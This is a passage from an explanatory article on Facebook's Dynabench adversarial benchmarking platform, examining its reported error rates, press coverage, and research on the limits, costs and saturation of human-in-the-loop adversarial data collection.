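Vidgen and colleagues published two sets of error rates. The December 2020 version of the paper describes 40,623 entries and reports that the model's error rate fell from 72.1% in the first round to 55.7% in the second and 35.8% in the last round with a live model. The final version describes 41,255 entries and gives rates of 54.7%, 34.3%, 27.8% and 27.7% for the four rounds. Both versions show a large improvement, but in the final version the rate barely changes after the third round.

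The researchers argued in the first version that the decline understated the model's progress because annotators had become better at fooling it. That is plausible, but the instructions had also changed. For example, the ban on templates stopped annotators from reusing a successful attack on dozens of groups, which could have lowered the error rate even if the model had not improved.

A separate test, *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020), gives some support to the claim of progress. It has short test cases for 29 abilities that a hate speech detector should have, based on earlier research and interviews with people from civil society organisations. Kiela and colleagues reported that the model from the final round scored 94% on HateCheck, higher than any model the test's creators had tried. The final version of *Learning from the Worst* reports a rise from 60% to 95% over the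 rounds.

HateCheck did not depend on any one target model, so it avoids the selection problem that affects adversarial test sets. But it was not fully independent of the training data, because Vidgen and Waseem helped create both, and both projects drew on earlier research into the same kinds of mistakes. The high score shows that the model had learned to handle many known problems, but it is weaker evidence that the model could handle unfamiliar ones.

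### The error rates in the 2021 paper

Kiela and colleagues summarised all four tasks with the validated model error rate, or vMER:

vMER = model errors confirmed by people ÷ all examples collected

The paper gave these figures:

| Task | Rounds | Examples | vMER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language inference | 4 | 170,294 | 33.24% |
| Question answering | 2 | 36,406 | 33.74% |
| Sentiment analysis | 3 | 19,975 | 35.00% |
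| Hate speech detection | 4 | 41,255 | 43.90% |

They concluded from these "very high" rates that natural language processing was "far from solved". But the examples and the rates seem to come from different data.

Inference could have had at most about 17,100 confirmed errors, but the formula gives about 56,600 (0.3324 × 170,294). ANLI supplied 169,265 of the examples, and Nie and colleagues had reported an error rate of 9.52% for it, or about 16,100 errors. The other 1,029 examples were newer and would add only 1,029 errors even if all of them had fooled the model.

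The most likely explanation is that the rate covers only the new examples. If 342 of the 1,029 were confirmed errors, the rate would round to 33.24%. The question answering figures fit the same explanation. *Beat the AI* had supplied 36,000 of the 36,406 questions, and 137 errors among the other 406 would round to 33.74%. The chance of both matches being accidental is about 1 in 240. Kiela and colleagues did not describe the calculation this way, so this is an inference. If it is right, the error rates for these two tasks are based on 1,435 examples, not the more than 200,000 in the table.

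The other two rows also differ from the original studies. For sentiment, the table gives 19,975 examples and a rate of 35%. The second round of DynaSent has the same number of examples, but workers fooled the model only about 19% of the time. The table lists three rounds, so the higher rate may come from a third that had just begun. For hate speech, the table gives 43.90%, while the final version of *Learning from the Worst* reports an overall error rate of 36.6% for the same number of entries.

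The totals are therefore a poor measure of what the public launch achieved. ANLI and *Beat the AI*, both completed before the launch, supplied 205,265 of the 267,930 examples, or 77%. Most of the rest came from paid crowdworkers and hired annotators, not from volunteers who came to the website to test a model.

The rates also don't show which task was hardest for models, because the tasks had different interfaces and target models and defined errors differently. An inference model counted as wrong if it chose the wrong one of three labels, while a question-answering model counted as wrong if its answer shared too few words with the annotator's. The hate speech annotators also had weeks of training and practice, while many crowdworkers had only brief instructions.

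Rates can differ widely even within the same task. In the experiment with computer-written questions, crowdworkers fooled the RoBERTa model trained on SQuAD and the adversarial questions 17.6% of the time. The 2021 table lists a rate of 33.74% for the second-round target, which had the same kind of training.

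## How researchers and the press received it, and how its claims have held up

Most of the launch coverage closely followed Facebook's own account. Engadget's *Facebook's new benchmarking system asks humans to interrogate AIs* repeated the claim that the process "cannot saturate" and called the system "largely unaffected by the issues that plague static benchmarks". The AI news site Synced (2020) summarised the launch post in similar terms six days later. Engadget also described visitors as "chatting" with the models, which was misleading because the models could only label a text or pick out an answer.

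VentureBeat was more sceptical. Its article described a "virtuous cycle" in which errors lead to better models, "at least in theory", but doubted that Dynabench would do much about bias, given Facebook's record. One investigation had found that Instagram's automated moderation was about 50% more likely to disable the accounts of Black users in the US than those of users whose activity suggested they were white. A Facebook spokesperson answered that measuring bias was still an open question, but that annotators would exploit any unwanted bias in a model and so produce the data to correct it. Kiela told Engadget much the same. But the people writing and checking examples would not challenge a prejudice they shared with the model.

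Facebook added a fairness score in 2021, with the Dynaboard evaluation tool, but acknowledged that it "leaves room for improvement". The method involved swapping gendered words, and VentureBeat pointed out that this could turn "this cat is his" into "this cat is her".

The other doubt was about crowd work. VentureBeat noted that bots had infiltrated Amazon Mechanical Turk and that badly paid workers often produce poor data. Facebook replied that Dynabench's openness would help it avoid such problems. In practice, researchers who used the platform's software mostly relied on conventional quality control, such as admitting only workers with high approval ratings.

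Kiela continued to present the project in talks. In his slides for a 2022 talk, which were published by AKBC, a conference on building knowledge bases, he called Dynabench a "community-based scientific experiment" and an effort to challenge "benchmarking dogma". He had sentences such as "I was served rather the opposite of haute cuisine" ready for a live demonstration. He still listed as questions whether the method brought faster progress, better measurements and fewer biases.

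The fullest defence of the platform is the Dynabench paper, which Kiela and colleagues published in June 2021 at NAACL, a major conference on language processing. They devoted several pages to objections, which they called "obvious and valid", and admitted that they did not have all the answers.

### Unnatural examples

People trying to fool a model may write things that nobody would otherwise write. Kiela and colleagues called this "a real risk" and suggested giving writers real sentences to edit, as in the sentiment task, and combining adversarial data with ordinary data. In *Beat the AI*, adding adversarial questions to the full SQuAD training set had not harmed a model's performance on ordinary questions.

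Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, put adversarial data to a stricter test. The team, which included Kiela and built its software on Dynabench's interface, was not hostile to the project. The researchers randomly assigned 741 crowdworkers to write questions against BERT, against another language model called ELECTRA, or with no model. All three groups worked from the same 10,000 Wikipedia passages, wrote five questions per passage and received the same base pay. Random assignment let the researchers attribute differences between the resulting questions to the model's presence.

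For each passage, the researchers took the questions that had fooled the model. They then randomly drew as many questions from everything the adversarial group had written, and as many again from the group without a model. The table shows how often RoBERTa gave exactly the right answer after training on each of the three sets from the BERT comparison. DROP is a reading test that requires numerical reasoning, and its creators also collected it adversarially.

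| Test set | Trained on questions that fooled BERT | Trained on a random sample of questions written against BERT | Trained on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Beat the AI* questions written against RoBERTa | 21.9% | 21.3% | 12.8% |
| DROP | 34.1% | 38.1% | 24.4% |
| SQuAD | 60.0% | 65.4% | 66.4% |
| NewsQA | 33.8% | 39.5% | 44.0% |
| TriviaQA | 37.0% | 43.3% | 47.0% |

Training on adversarial questions improved results on adversarial tests but usually worsened them on other tests. When the researchers trained BERT instead, training on ordinary questions gave significantly better results on nine of 12 outside datasets, by more than ten points on six of them. Training on the random sample of adversarialQuestions also gave better results on most tests than training on only the successful attacks. Discarding the attempts that failed to fool the model seems to have made the training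 data worse.

Adding each set to 23,100 existing questions solved only part of the problem. On further questions like the existing ones, RoBERTa scored between 72% and 74% whatever the researchers added, which agrees with *Beat the AI*. But on TriviaQA, adding the questions that had fooled BERT lowered its score from 47.5% to 38.8%, while adding ordinary ones raised it slightly, to 48.0%.

The mix of questions helps explain this. In a sample of 1,130 ordinary questions, 220 began with "who" and 148 with "when". Among 1,130 questions that had fooled BERT, 159 began with "who" and only 50 with "when". Kaushik and colleagues suggested that workers learned to ask about other things because BERT was already good at names and dates. The data then contained fewer examples of questions that people commonly ask.

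These findings all came from a single round of collection. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) ran 20 rounds to see whether the drawbacks would fade. This team also included Kiela and other Facebook researchers. Crowdworkers wrote hypotheses about ten passages from old books, with 550 hypotheses per round in each of three groups. One group had no model to attack, one faced the same model throughout, and one faced a model that the researchers retrained after every round. The researchers and five outside specialists wrote about 1,000 test examples without using a model.

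For the first four rounds, the model trained on ordinary data was the most accurate. It then lost its lead, and by round 20 the model trained on data from the retrained-model group made 26% fewer errors than it did. The adversarial examples also had more varied vocabulary and grammar and fewer annotation artifacts, which supports one of Facebook's launch promises.

This is the best evidence that adversarial data can improve a model's performance outside adversarial tests. But the test used the same ten passages as the training data. The result shows that many rounds can teach a model to reason well about a few texts, but not how many rounds a similar gain would take on texts the model has never seen.

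### Overfitting to the target model

Annotators might concentrate so heavily on one model's weaknesses that the data reveals little about other models. Kiela and colleagues recommended using a mix of target models, as in the fourth round of the inference task. They also conceded that annotators cannot work against models that don't exist yet, and called this "a very valid criticism". They hoped that a varied group of good models would fail in roughly the same places as later models.

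Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, found signs of the problem in ANLI. They trained a range of models on ordinary inference data and tested them on the adversarial rounds. On rounds 2 and 3, most models scored about as well as chance, and only the largest versions of DeBERTa, a newer model, did better. RoBERTa, the model that people had set out to fool when writing the examples, scored well below chance.

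The same researchers studied an automated relative of Dynabench's method, in which a program removes examples that are easy for a chosen model from an existing test. Most of their 18 models scored 80% to 90% on the full MultiNLI test, but none scored above 45% on the examples left after filtering with the strongest model. The models' ranking depended on which model was used for filtering, and human annotators had agreed less about the remaining examples. Phang and colleagues cautioned that they could not draw equally strong conclusions about datasets that people write to fool models, because there were too few of them. They advised against judging an adversarial dataset's difficulty by the score of the model it targeted.

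Bowman and Dahl (2021) argued in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* that building a test from one model's mistakes creates bad incentives. Suppose models A and B each answer 90% of all questions correctly but never miss the same question. On a test built from A's mistakes, A scores zero and B gets a perfect score, although neither is better. A research group could therefore move up the leaderboard by making its model get different questions wrong, for example by avoiding the data A was trained on. The test also leaves out what A already does well, so a new model could lose those abilities without anyone noticing.

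Kiela and colleagues partly answered this by recommending that researchers test models on every round and on good static tests, perhaps giving recent rounds more weight. That would catch a model that had lost old skills, but it would also make Dynabench a supplement to static benchmarks instead of a replacement. Bowman and Dahl still thought adversarial testing could usefully accompany a conventional benchmark, through occasional competitions in which people try to fool several systems and compare how difficult it is. Dynabench's live error rate is close to this idea, so their criticism applies mainly to the datasets Dynabench produces.

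### Comparing scores and reading them

Kiela and colleagues planned to have researchers upload their models so that the platform could score old and new models on the same rounds, which would make results from different rounds comparable. Dynaboard later made this possible. But uploading a model cannot recreate the original round, in which a particular group of people tried to fool a particular model in real time.

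In the randomised question-answering study by Kaushik and colleagues, ELECTRA did slightly better than BERT on a fixed test, with an F1 score of 81.2 against 80.5. But the reported dataset sizes imply that workers fooled ELECTRA with roughly 35% of their questions and BERT with about 27%, so the live contest reversed the ranking. This may be because the contest exposed weaknesses that the fixed test had missed, or because the workers facing ELECTRA were better at the task. A model's error rate alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

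Researchers can also misread scores on adversarial test sets. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021) warned that his field had begun to understate what its models could do. A test made up only of a model's errors is a poor measure of its ability, and a careful person could fail such a test too. People often disagree about the right label for reasonable reasons, so a person would score 0% on a test built only from cases where their judgement differed from the majority's. Bowman concluded that absolute scores on such tests are "meaningless as measures of model capabilities". He cited papers that had used ANLI results as proof of general failings, such as an inability to take account of negation, without mentioning how ANLI's creators had chosen the examples.

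His argument is strongest for target models and their close relatives, and weaker for models that were never targets, such as GPT-3. It also does not apply directly to Dynabench's validated model error rate, which counts failed attacks as well as successful ones. That rate, however, depends on the attackers' skill and persistence. The high rates in the 2021 paper show that people could still find many errors, but they do not measure how often the models would fail in ordinary use.

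### Cost

Adversarial examples cost more, nearly twice as much in ANLI's case, and Dynabench's designers called the extra expense a "research bet". Nie and colleagues had already suggested a detailed study of the trade-off.

In the randomised study, Kaushik and colleagues paid workers $0.15 per question and another $0.15 for each question that fooled the model. At the error rates implied by their data, each question that fooled the model cost about $0.70 in workers' pay when the target was BERT and $0.58 when it was ELECTRA, compared with $0.15 for an ordinary question. These figures leave out the cost of checking. The study compared equal numbers of questions, so the adversarial data did worse on most outside tests despite costing several times as much.

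Static tests also need more examples as models improve. Bowman and Dahl estimated that a few thousand examples are enough to detect an improvement from 80% to 81% accuracy. Detecting an improvement from 98% to 98.1%, which removes the same share of the remaining errors, takes about a hundred times as many. Adversarial collection avoids the need for huge numbers of easy questions.

### Whether more rounds bring more progress

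Kiela and colleagues expected repeated rounds to eventually correct any bias in the models. In *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (2022), Shirali, Abebe and Hardt examined mathematically whether repeated rounds guarantee such progress.

They generously assumed that annotators find a fair sample of all the current model's mistakes. They also assumed that the next model learns from equal shares of the original data and each earlier model's mistakes, and gets at most a small fraction ε of this mix wrong. At the end, all the models vote on each answer.

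Suppose ε is 1%, so the original model gets 1% of the original examples wrong. Those mistakes make up half of the next model's training mix. The next model can be wrong on only 1% of that mix, so it can repeat at most 2% of the original model's mistakes. The two models are therefore both wrong on at most 0.02% of the original examples (2% of 1%). With a third model, the same reasoning limits the error of a majority vote to about 0.11%, because the vote is wrong only when at least two models fail on the same example. In general, three rounds reduce the error from the order of ε to the order of ε².

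After the third round, the guarantee no longer holds. Each new round adds another set of mistakes to the mix, so every older set takes up a smaller share. With a hundred equal shares, each is only 1% of the mix, and a model allowed 1% error could get an entire old set wrong again. Shirali and colleagues proved that in some cases the error never falls below ε²/8, however many rounds follow. If ε, the allowed error, is 1%, that limit is 0.00125%. The error can therefore still fall after the third round, even in these cases, but more rounds cannot guarantee that it keeps falling towards zero.

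Disputed labels make matters worse because no model can reliably predict a label that is essentially random. Annotators therefore keep returning the same examples as "mistakes", and these take up a growing part of the data. Dynabench has other people check examples, which also keeps ambiguous ones from accumulating over many rounds. However, Nie and colleagues verified ANLI's development and test examples but not every training example.

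Shirali and colleagues also simulated the process on CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled pictures, and on SNLI. They kept only examples that an initial model had classified correctly, so that a perfect score was possible, and then repeatedly gave more weight to the examples the latest model got wrong. The error, averaged over 100 runs on CIFAR-10 and 50 on SNLI, levelled off above zero. No people took part, so the simulation could not capture annotators who invent new kinds of attack.

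That may be one reason the 20-round experiment looks more encouraging. In that experiment, adversarial data overtook ordinary data only after the fourth round, when the theory no longer guarantees much. The two results are compatible because a theorem about the worst case does not predict what happens in a typical project. Even so, Wallace and colleagues stopped at 20 rounds because their models' scores on held-out examples had begun to level off.

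### Whether the process can saturate

Dynabench's designers expected its individual datasets to saturate. Kiela and colleagues wrote that Dynabench "anticipates dataset saturation", and *Dynatask* (2022) describes tools for revising a benchmark "as models saturate the original version".

ANLI has remained useful as a benchmark for longer than GLUE did. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) describes a model with three times as many parameters as GPT-3. On ANLI's second round, the model scored 36.6% with no solved examples in the prompt and 39.7% with one, compared with 35.4% and 33.9% for GPT-3. In November 2024, five years after ANLI's release, *Lost in Inference* reported tests of six models from the Llama and Mistral families. ANLI still separated stronger models from weaker ones and was challenging even for the largest, Llama 3.1 405B. The researchers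 found almost no sign that the models had benefited from seeing the test questions during training.

This supports the hope that adversarial datasets would last longer and so justify some of their cost. It does not show that ANLI is still hard in late 2026, because AI has advanced a lot since those models appeared. Low scores can also have causes other than lack of skill, such as labels on which reasonable people disagree.

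Saturation is still a problem across the field. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied it systematically in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. Zeerak Talat, one of the owners of Dynabench's hate speech task, was among the advisers.

People could still fool the models at the end of these experiments, but doing so generally became harder. In the 20-round experiment, the workers' success rate fell against the model that researchers kept retraining and stayed roughly constant against the fixed one. In ANLI, workers had to write about twice as many examples for each confirmed error in the third round as in the first. If the model erred on only 1% of examples, they would have to write 100 on average to find each error. The process could therefore become too expensive to continue long before the models stopped making mistakes.
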